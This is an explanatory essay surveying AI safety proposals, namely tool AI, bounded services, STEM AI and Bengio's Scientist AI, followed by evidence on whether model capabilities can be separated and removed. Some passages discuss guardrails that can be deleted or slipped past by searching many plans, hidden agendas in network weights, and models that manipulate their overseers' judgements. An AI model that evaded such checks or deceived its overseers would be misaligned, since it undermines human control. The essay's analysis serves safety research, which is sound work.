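### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. His model was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but does not act on them. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given the data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, whereas a tool shows the user *A*, its probable intermediate outcomes and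 other actions that score nearly as well, and leaves the decision to the user. Karnofsky thought that any system in which the calculation can be separated from the execution could run as a tool, however powerful the calculation.

A tool AI still searches for an action, *A*, but doesn't carry it out, so Yudkowsky's worry about disastrous plans applies in full. Tool AI helps most where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Google Maps avoids the problem because a driver can see at a glance that a route doesn't go through a lake, but nobody can check a 400-page plan for reorganising an economy that way.

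### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) replaces the single general agent with Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources, deliver the result and stop. A city that wants a bridge might use one service to survey the river, another to propose designs and a third to look for flaws in them. The collection is comprehensive because one service develops new services, so together they could do anything a general agent could learn to do. AI would still speed up its own development, but through research and engineering spread over many systems, with no program rewriting itself.

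Like a chess program whose only goal is to win its current game, a service with a short task has little reason to resist being switched off next week. Combining such services into a ten-year project is difficult because a person or an AI has to keep track of the project's purpose, notice when the parts no longer fit together, and order new work. People could do this, but they would limit how fast the project can go, and an AI that did it would look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

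General-purpose language models also complicate his picture. A single set of weights can translate, write code and plan, so the bounds now have to come from the task each running copy receives rather than from what the model knows.

### Science without people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for AI systems that do not model how people think. Suppose a system designs bridges and an engineer inspects each design. If the system knows nothing about engineers, a design that looks sound to her probably is sound, because the system did not choose it for how it would look to her. A system that can predict her reactions may find unsound designs that she would approve, and then her inspection is no longer an independent check.

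Evan Hubinger proposed one such design, STEM AI, in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). A developer would train a model only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure that its reasoning covered nothing else. Such a model would be poorly equipped to deceive its overseers, but it would also be useless for the many jobs that involve dealing with people.

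STEM AI limits a model's ability to persuade but leaves its knowledge of chemistry intact, so it addresses the danger that the model manipulates its makers but not the danger that a customer uses it to make nerve gas. Bostrom also points out that a scientific database carries traces of the people who compiled it, so a model trained on one could still learn about people. Experiments are needed to determine how well leaving data out of training works.

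### Staying out of a dangerous region

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to avoid building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in that combination. AlphaFold is excellent at one task and does nothing else. A driverless car is autonomous and skilled, but only at driving. A chatbot that acts only when asked a question is skilled and general but not very autonomous. Aguirre thinks people can govern the risks of systems like these as they govern those of other powerful technologies. A system with all three properties, at or above the level of the best humans, could replace people outright, and he expects that nobody could control it.

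He would use the law to keep developers from combining all three properties. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers who still combined all three would be strictly liable for any harm, while those who built more limited systems would get some protection from liability. But a chatbot already has two of the three properties, so the proposal's success depends on how hard it is to add the third.

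A regulator would also have to measure autonomy separately from skill. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions for this: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how long it persists with a goal.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, applies the same idea to every capability at once. On a graph with one axis for each thing an AI can do, some combinations of abilities are enough to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, and some are enough to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz conjectures, contrary to the level claim, that a "Goldilocks Zone" lies between these two thresholds, where a system is strong in what its job needs and weak in whatever would make that strength dangerous.

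The post lists required and forbidden abilities for particular jobs. An AI laboratory assistant has to read the literature, design searches for new drugs and run tests on tissue. It must not be good at modelling human psychology, or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. This combination is at least plausible, since drug chemistry and persuasion have little in common. The list for a programming agent is less plausible. The agent has to be good at software engineering but unable to plant a vulnerability deliberately, although anyone who can find and fix a vulnerability knows what one looks like.

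Mateusz calls a field high-risk when its useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate, and he accepts that such fields are common. The post excludes the automation of AI safety research as a whole, because people understand that field too poorly to set the bounds. So the zone may well exist for some jobs and not for others, depending on whether the domain claim is true of each.

### How Scientist AI would work

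The most detailed design is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, written as statements about what causes what. An inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and returns the probability of *Y*.

The world model weights each theory *T* by how well it predicts the data *D* and by how short it is:

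P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) · 2^(−ℓ(*T*))

where ℓ(*T*) is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. The inference machine then averages over the theories. If the question itself carries no evidence about which theory is right, this gives

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) · P(*T* | *D*)

with the sum running over all theories. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a laboratory asks whether a new compound would poison a river, and that two theories fit the existing data equally well. The first takes 20 bits and gives a 1% chance of poisoning. The second takes 22 bits and gives 90%. The two extra bits make the second theory four times less probable, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the answer is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.188. Ordinary training could settle on the first theory alone and report 1%, because nothing in the data counts against it.

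Nobody can sum over every possible theory, so neural networks would approximate both formulas. The world model would also generate artificial examples to train the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can practise on as many games as the rules can produce.

Scientist AI would also treat text differently from a language model, which learns to imitate what people write, including lies. Its data would record "someone wrote *X*" as the observed fact, and the model would treat the truth of *X* as one possible cause of the writing. The model would then learn to explain human goals without being trained to copy them.

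### Why its designers think it has no goals

According to the 2025 paper, an agent must have intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness to be dangerous. An agent is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs has no such preference if it learns only from the probability it gave to the correct labels, but it gains one if its training counts mistakes about cats double.

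Scientist AI would resemble the first program. Given the data and the preference for short theories, each consistent question has exactly one correct probability, and training pushes the network toward it. Neither formula includes a term for how the answer will be used. The data are fixed in advance, so the network's outputs can't change what it learns from, and it answers each query with no memory of earlier ones.

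Predictions that influence the outcome they predict are an exception. If a forecast of 5% for a bank run keeps depositors calm and a forecast of 90% sends them to the bank, either forecast may prove accurate, and choosing between them means choosing what happens. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

A larger gap is that these arguments apply to the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. Some of the network's errors might fit together as if a hidden planner had arranged them. The 2025 paper replies that a theory with a hidden agenda is longer and therefore less probable (1,024 times less for 10 extra bits), and that planning uses computation the network needs for accurate prediction. But the first reply applies only to the theories, and a planner could be in the weights of the network that evaluates them.

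Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, took up this gap. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, behind a filter that withholds risky answers, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

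probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* · *R*

If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes a few lines, and the only hard part is showing that *R* and *C* are small.

The argument about *C* is that no step of training rewards a predictor for what happens after its deployment, so nothing steers training toward dangerous predictors. The argument about *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a filter for a mental-health chatbot that would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each of those 10,000 errors independently had a 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10^(−20,000). They say the theorem doesn't assume independence. That would be a bad assumption, because a predictor that underrates the harm of flattery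 could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason.

Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly, but researchers could search among predictors with similar losses. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that *R* is small.

### From predictor to agent

Even a perfect predictor with no goals is very easy to turn into an agent. Suppose someone wants to save a failing company and has two options. The predictor gives a 0.2 chance of success for action A, cutting prices, and 0.7 for action B, finding a partner. A short program could do the rest:

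1. Ask the predictor for the chance of success of each available action.
2. Carry out the action with the highest figure.
3. Add the result to the description of the situation and return to step 1.

The program chooses B. If B fails and the new figures are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, it switches to A. It keeps pursuing the same goal when it meets obstacles, which is all Soares meant by wanting. Over ten separate choices like the first, it would succeed seven times on average, while a program that chose at random would succeed 4.5 times. All of that advantage comes from the predictor, so a better predictor makes the agent more capable, even though the predictor itself still doesn't want anything.

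Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what to do and feeding back the results. Part of their answer is that the goal is then written in code outside the predictor. Here the goal is the word "success" in step 1, which anyone can read and change, whereas an agent from ordinary training may have aims that nobody wrote down. This helps against hidden goals, but not if the person who writes step 1 has bad intentions.

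Another copy of Scientist AI serves as a guardrail. Before step 2, it estimates the chance that the action does serious harm. Suppose the limit is 0.01, and the chance is 0.03 for B and 0.001 for A. The guardrail blocks B, so the program has to use A, which has only a 0.2 chance of success. The owner, or anyone who steals the system, can delete the guardrail, so the designers also call for security measures, laws and international treaties.

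A guardrail gets weaker as the program considers more actions. If it wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, a program that examines a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass, and will choose the one it expects to be most successful. The 2025 paper proposes that the guardrail should be at least as capable as the system it checks and should reject requests that rest on very improbable premises. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover hostile queries or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

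### What exists so far

Of these designs, only narrow tools have been used at scale. Many drivers use route planners, and Mateusz cites AlphaFold as proof that a bounded system can be very valuable. Neither is general, so neither shows that a general system can work without autonomy. Many companies sell AI services, but no one has assembled the full collection of services Drexler describes. No developer has publicly reported a broad, frontier-sized model trained on science but not on material about people. Aguirre's caps and liability rules are still proposals.

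Scientist AI is mostly a proposal. As of 2025, researchers had tried its methods for generating theories only in particular subjects, and only on theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to handle. The 2026 paper specifies what the text processing must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and leaves empirical tests to future work. The full design would also require training from scratch, because a model built from an existing language model may inherit human drives. The 2025 plan for the short term was to fine-tune an existing model as a guardrail.

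LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, now develops Scientist AI. It has published a non-technical overview of the design, in which a generator does the creative thinking and a neutral estimator checks it. It has also published experiments showing that existing models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity. These experiments are relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but they don't test Scientist AI. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, which it called essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale.

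### Gwern's argument that agents win

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave two reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) to expect that developers would pass over designs like these. The first is economic, because a tool has to wait for a person. For example, DeepMind's system for cooling Google's data centres at first recommended settings for operators to apply. The operators said this took too much effort, and in 2018 DeepMind gave the system direct control under their supervision. It makes a new decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. An operator who needed two minutes to carry out each one would spend 9.6 hours a day on them. In high-speed share trading, a person could not keep up at all.

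The other reason, a technical one, is that learning and reasoning involve many choices, such as which data to study next, how long to work on a problem, and which experiment to run to settle a question. Gwern argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning to make these choices well will be more intelligent than one that only predicts. If so, a developer who builds only tools would have a slower and less capable product.

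One reply to the technical argument is that choosing what to compute is different from choosing what happens in the world. A chess program can learn which positions to examine more closely without acquiring any aim outside the game. Bengio and colleagues propose a network that suggests experiments for people to carry out, choosing them in proportion to how much they would reduce uncertainty between theories. Nobody has yet shown that this approach can match reinforcement learning at scale. A fair test would give both methods the same computing power and the same scientific problems. If the network fell far behind, Gwern would be right about the technical argument as well as the economic one.

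The economic argument is weaker where speed matters less. A new drug spends years in trials, so a week of human review adds little delay. Where speed matters more, the replies mostly depend on changing the rules. Aguirre's liability scheme would make autonomous systems more expensive for their developers. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope safe tools would make it easier to agree on limits, since countries could get many of the benefits of agents without using them.

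LawZero has itself moved some way toward agents. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the predictor as a current research direction. Separate, auditable code would take the actions, and a guardrail would withhold any answer it classifies as too risky.

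## Is intelligence one ability or many? Evidence from test scores

STEM AI and Mateusz's bounded AI both require a developer to leave a subject out of a capable system. Whether this is possible depends on how a skill like virology works inside the system. The skill might have its own mechanisms, or it might be a general method of thinking applied to viruses.

### A single core or many skills

Yudkowsky and Soares believe there is a general method of thinking, and Yudkowsky expects AI systems to learn it if they are trained hard enough. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he attributes general intelligence to a "relatively simple core structure" that works in any orderly environment. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, adds that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. He expects a system to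 start thinking this way if it is trained far enough.

Yudkowsky also used arithmetic to explain why it would be hard to make such a system accept being switched off. He compared this to taking a system that has learned the general rules of addition and teaching it, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might produce that answer on familiar problems, but he expects the exception to break on new ones. The same reasoning would apply to a model that understands biology but has a deliberate gap in its knowledge of virology.

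The economist Robin Hanson holds the opposite view, that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. He thinks a system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and that there is no single place to improve them all.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, gave this picture a mathematical form. They proposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, or quanta, and that training acquires the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the *k*th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*². A model with the first *n* skills still goes wrong wherever it needs a later one, and the frequencies of all the later ones add up to roughly

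1/(*n*+1)² + 1/(*n*+2)² + … ≈ 1/*n*

so twice as many skills means about half as much remaining loss. The loss falls smoothly even though each skill arrives all at once, which would explain why language models improve so steadily with size and still sometimes acquire an ability suddenly. Michaud and his co-authors confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They then sorted a real language model's behaviour into skills by looking at how each prediction would change the weights, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the expected curve.

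*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the skills this method finds often don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. The quantization model also usually treats skills as independent, though a network may have to learn some before others, as in the "domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025).

The effect of removing virology from a model depends on whether its skills are separate chunks or share a common core. If they are separate, the model gets worse only at text that uses the removed chunks, including any other biology that relies on them. If they share a core, the removal may damage it and lower scores in every subject. If the core survives, the model can work out much of virology again from what it still knows.

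However, a core doesn't supply facts. People tens of thousands of years ago could presumably have learned astrophysics, but nobody knew the distance to the Sun until someone measured it. So a model with a perfect core and no virology would still lack the facts about viruses that people can learn only from experiments. But it would learn the subject quickly, as would a reference model that had never studied it. The removal could therefore pass the three-part test for clean removal and still give little protection against someone who gave the model a virology textbook.

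Few people now argue that intelligence is purely one ability or purely many. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that it does, but that the skills overlap substantially. A commenter on *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* argued that the record favours the many-skills view, since logic, planning, strategic games, language and art all once seemed to require a core of generality and then turned out to be decomposable. But a language model can do most of those things with a single set of weights, which fits poorly with the claim that they are decomposable.

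### How many factors the scores contain

Psychologists have looked for a general ability in human test scores since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods. The researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, and repeats this for the variation that remains. Factor analysis is similar, but first sets aside the variation specific to each test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

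If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, the first component accounts for 6.4/10, or 64%, of the variance, and each of the other nine accounts for 4%. To decide which components are real, researchers usually run a parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components that are larger than those from the random tables.

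The early studies found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three in 29 language models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024), cited in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), found that a single factor explained 66% of the variance in scores across 591 models. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan et al., 2024) found that three components explained about 97% of the variance in standard benchmark scores, and interpreted them as general ability, reasoning and programming. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI.

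All these studies used models that are now old, but studies from 2026 mostly still find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed scores on widely used benchmarks, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used a small set of tests in knowledge, mathematics and code. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in six domains, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) analysed cybersecurity tasks.

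| Study | Models | Tests | Variance in first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

The shares rise as the samples shrink, which is a reason not to take the last two rows too seriously. Ten models can't produce more than nine components, whatever their abilities. If a small sample contains a few weak models and a few strong ones, almost any two tests will rank them in much the same order.

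### The second dimension

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at its centre:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α were 0.1, for example, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140. Because each model has only one *C*, the formula predicts that a model ahead on one benchmark will be ahead on all of them. This fits the real scores fairly well.

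Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a separate analysis of the data behind the index, found that the first component explained only about half the variance. A second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Epoch interprets this as a sign that Anthropic prioritized agentic coding, and that this work did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch had to fill in missing scores using those of the most similar models, which may make the data look simpler than they are.

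Other recent studies also suggest that test scores reflect more than one dimension. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors each explained more than would be expected from random data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted hidden scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Its predictions were best with two dimensions and got worse with more.

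Models may still have more than two abilities. A third dimension improves predictions only if there are enough scores to estimate it. Virology, without the rest of biology, is about as narrow as a skill that only one of 133 benchmarks measures. When an analysis gives every benchmark equal weight, such a skill can account for at most 1/133, or 0.75%, of the total variance, even if it is completely independent of everything else, so the analysis would treat it as noise.

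The evidence for several dimensions gets stronger when people take the tests too. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract picture puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. No single value of *C* can produce both patterns. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore estimated four abilities for each model and each group of people, and labelled them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Four abilities predicted left-out scores far better than one did. However, only 6% of the cells in the score table were filled, and the calculation settled on one set of axes only with the added assumptions that experts are at least as good as other people at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones.

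### Why correlated skills may still be separable

Children with bigger feet know more words because both foot size and vocabulary grow with age, though neither affects the other. Similarly, newer and larger models are better at almost everything, so scores on different tests correlate across any sample that spans several years. If two skills each correlate at 0.9 with a model's scale and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

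That is higher than the median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports between models' ranks on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates raises these numbers, since a model from 2025 will outscore GPT-2 on almost any test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that both factor models and observational scaling laws wrongly treat scale as a capability. Its own model, which separates scale from capability, made better predictions than the scaling laws.

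Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay for progress on each because customers want all of them. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. If the contingent world is real, a developer could in principle stop paying for one of the abilities.

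Scale is not the only thing that can make unrelated skills look like one. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that human test scores could correlate without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 independent elements, and each test uses a random 60 of them and adds them up. Each element in the second test has a 60% chance of being in the first as well, so two tests share 60 × 0.6 = 36 elements on average. If every element varies equally, then

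correlation = shared elements / elements per test = 36/60 = 0.6

The first component of ten such tests would account for about 64% of the variance, by the formula given earlier. Ilić and Gignac found 66%. Hanson has likewise argued that if most tasks use many modules, a common factor will appear even when the modules vary independently.

In Thomson's model, a dangerous skill is hard to remove when there are many useful skills to protect. Suppose test A measures a dangerous skill and test B a useful one. A developer can delete the 24 elements that A uses and B doesn't, which removes 40% of A's elements and none of B's. But a third test would probably use about 14 of those 24, so protecting it as well leaves about 10 to delete. With nine useful tests to protect, the expected number left is 60 × 0.4⁹, or about 0.016, so the developer almost certainly can't delete any of A's elements without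 harming a useful skill.

Suppose instead that all ten tests share the same 36 elements and each has 24 of its own. Every pair still correlates at 0.6, but the developer can now delete A's own 24 elements without affecting any other test, however many tests there are. In the random arrangement, some pairs of tests correlate a little more than others, typically by about 0.04. But in a sample of 84 models, chance alone moves a correlation of 0.6 by about 0.07, so the developer could not tell from the scores which arrangement was present.

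### Selective loss in people

Human scores on different mental tests also correlate positively. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, psychologists typically attribute 40 to 60% of the variance to a general factor. Yet brain injury can remove one ability and leave most of the others. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes, and he formed almost no new lasting memories of events. When the psychologist Brenda Milner tested him in 1955, his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory test where 100 is average.

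So a person can lose a single ability even though scores across the population show a general factor. Molaison's case also meets the third part of the test for clean removal, because the ability did not return over decades of daily life and experiments. But forming memories is a whole faculty with its own place in the brain, and nobody has found such a place for virology in a language model's weights. An injury that removed a doctor's knowledge of viruses but spared her knowledge of vaccines would be a much closer parallel, and it would be far more surprising than Molaison's.

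### What uneven profiles add

Current models are good at some things and oddly weak at others. At the end of August 2026, the four-axis index placed the best models above every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge. They were roughly level with a skilled generalist in agentic work and still behind the experts on abstract puzzles. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* cautions that the science result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On one chemistry test, the experts averaged only 43%, while the best model scored 81%.

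A single scale hides such profiles. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that the usual linear scale ranks narrow AI below people even when it beats them at its one task, because people can do many other tasks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its domain.

Uneven scores are decent evidence against a core that raises every skill by the same amount. They are much weaker evidence against the domain claim, because the gaps are mostly between distant skills. Writing software and reading pictures are very different, so a developer can't tell from a gap between them whether virology can be separated from immunology.

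The four-axis index does contain one result about more closely related subjects. That chemistry test and a similar one for biology come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons. In the index, both fall on the same axis as ordinary graduate-level science questions, so models that score higher on ordinary science also tend to score higher on the dangerous kind. This fits the domain claim, but it would also happen if most developers trained their models on much the same scientific text and did not try to separate the two kinds of knowledge.

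There is less evidence on whether cybersecurity skill belongs to the general factor. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and a factor drawn mainly from other subjects can't establish that cyber skill is part of it. Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build a separate cyber index.

### Why a removed skill could escape notice

Suppose a developer removed only one skill from a model. If its score on one of 39 benchmarks fell from 80% to 25%, its plain average across all 39 would fall by 1.4 points, which is less than many ordinary updates change it. Adding that model to a sample of 84 would hardly alter the factors either. The domain claim could therefore be false for a model in the sample without the analysis showing it.

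Researchers find high correlations between models' scores on dangerous virology and their scores on other biology, but these don't show whether the two skills can be separated. Low correlations would have been more informative, and would have counted against the domain claim, because they would have meant that developers were already separating the two skills by accident. Most released models would be about as strong in one as in the other. Models that are strong in other biology and weak in dangerous virology could be rare or missing because no such model is possible, or because hardly anyone has tried to build one. An experimenter can find out by changing what a model learns and measuring which other skills change with it.

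## Experiments on training narrow systems

The most direct experiment is to teach a network only one skill and see whether it becomes as good at it as a network that learned many. A developer could also train a general model and remove everything except the wanted skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried both in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They began from the observation that the best AI systems in any one field are now general, so a model that excels at coding also contains plenty of information about Roman history and home cooking.

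### A skill that needs stepping stones

The quantization model, which Michaud had also helped develop, treats skills as independent. For this experiment he and his co-authors wanted a task in which one skill depends on others, so they used parity. The parity of a set of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

Each example was a string of 64 bits, plus a few extra bits that indicated which task to do. Each of the four subtasks was to compute the parity of a particular four bits, and the combined task was to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits. The network had to learn which of the 64 bits mattered by training on examples labeled with the right answer.

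Suppose the four sets of bits read 1011, 0000, 1001 and 0111. Their parities are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The parity of all 16 bits is 0, since there are eight ones, and the parity of the four answers is also 0. These two parities always match, so a network that can do the four subtasks needs only one more short step to do the combined task.

Michaud and his co-authors trained 40 networks on equal amounts of all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the combined task within 2 billion samples. Those 27 typically needed fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, again for 2 billion samples, and none learned it.

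Part of the reason is that there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Also, a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still can't predict their parity better than chance, so training has almost no way to improve it gradually. With the subtasks in the data, the network can find four small sets of bits separately and then combine them. Michaud and colleagues think that the first layer of the network computes the four parities and the second combines them. This fits their finding that networks with only one such layer learned the combined task more slowly and less often (19 of 40), and that widening the single layer to match the number of weights in the two-layer networks didn't help.

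They call the task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real subjects. They also point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to be trained on a broad collection of text.

The "broad" training data here were also fairly narrow, covering only the four easier skills that the hard one depends on. The result is a good reason to teach a narrow system the prerequisites of its job, but not to teach it unrelated material, such as facts about Rome for a coding model.

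Where the dangerous skill comes in such a chain matters for the domain claim. If it comes at the end, as the combined task does, a developer can leave it out of the training data and keep everything before it, though someone else could then add the last step with fairly little extra training. If it is a step on the way to useful skills, leaving it out may make those skills much harder to learn. Virology probably contains both kinds of skill. Understanding how a virus enters a cell helps people make vaccines, while a recipe for making a virus spread faster contributes very little to what a hospital needs.

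### Cutting a general network down

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, usually neurons, which are its small computing units. If every skill had its own neurons, it would be easy to narrow a general network by deleting the neurons for unwanted skills.

Michaud and his co-authors trained small networks on two families of parity tasks, then tried to keep the combined skill of the first family while removing that of the second. They removed each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the wanted task changed, and then deleted the neurons that mattered least. Some neurons mattered to both families. After they had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one too, so some of it must have survived. The result depended a lot on a network's random initial weights. In some networks, the two skills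 were separate enough for pruning to remove the second permanently.

They then trained the networks further on the wanted task, with a sparsity penalty added to the loss:

total loss = *L* + λ · Σ √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

The sum runs over neurons, and the *w*s under each root are the weights of one neuron. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds λ√(9 + 16) = 5λ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking a neuron from 1 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as shrinking it from 5 to 4, so the penalty pushes small neurons toward zero as strongly as large ones. Neurons that do nothing for the wanted task therefore shrink to zero, while the useful ones remain because removing them would raise *L* by more than it lowered the penalty. After 10,000 steps of training with this penalty, the networks kept the wanted skill under much heavier pruning, and the unwanted skill could not be recovered at any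 level of pruning.

The results were less clean for language models. The same team took Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, and tried to keep only its ability to predict Python code. Deleting neurons raised the loss quickly, but further training on Python lowered it again. The sparsity penalty made the model easier to prune but reduced its performance somewhat, and it was more efficient overall to prune first and then retrain.

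As a check, they also deleted parts at random. This did more harm at first, but the difference disappeared with retraining. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. When the carefully pruned model had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. So there don't seem to be "Python neurons" in this model, or at least none that their scoring method could find.

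They describe that method as simple and accept that a better one might separate skills more cleanly. A more serious gap for capability control is that they tested the pruned language models only on Python. They showed that a smaller model can keep one skill, but they did not measure what it lost, so it may have kept much of its ability in chemistry, for example.

Pruning beat both training a small Python model from scratch and distilling one (training a small network to match the output probabilities of a larger one). For a given size and loss, the pruned models needed much less data, not counting the data already used to train the general model. *Small LLMs* (2026) included that data in its comparison, for small models that were still general. In one case, a model trained on 200 billion tokens, pruned to half its size and retrained on another 50 billion reached a loss of 2.54. A model of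 the same final size trained from scratch reached 2.64 on 50 billion tokens and 2.49 on the full 250 billion. Starting from a general model is convenient if one already exists, but it may not be necessary.

### Larger models with separate experts

Many of the largest language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which might make skills easier to separate. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 256 experts per layer.

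Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, looked for experts that ranked in the top half for one subject and not for the others. They removed these and tested the model again, without retraining it:

| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
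| Mathematics only | 67.3% | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| Science only | 79.3% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Coding only | 78.7% | 71.7% | 55.7% |

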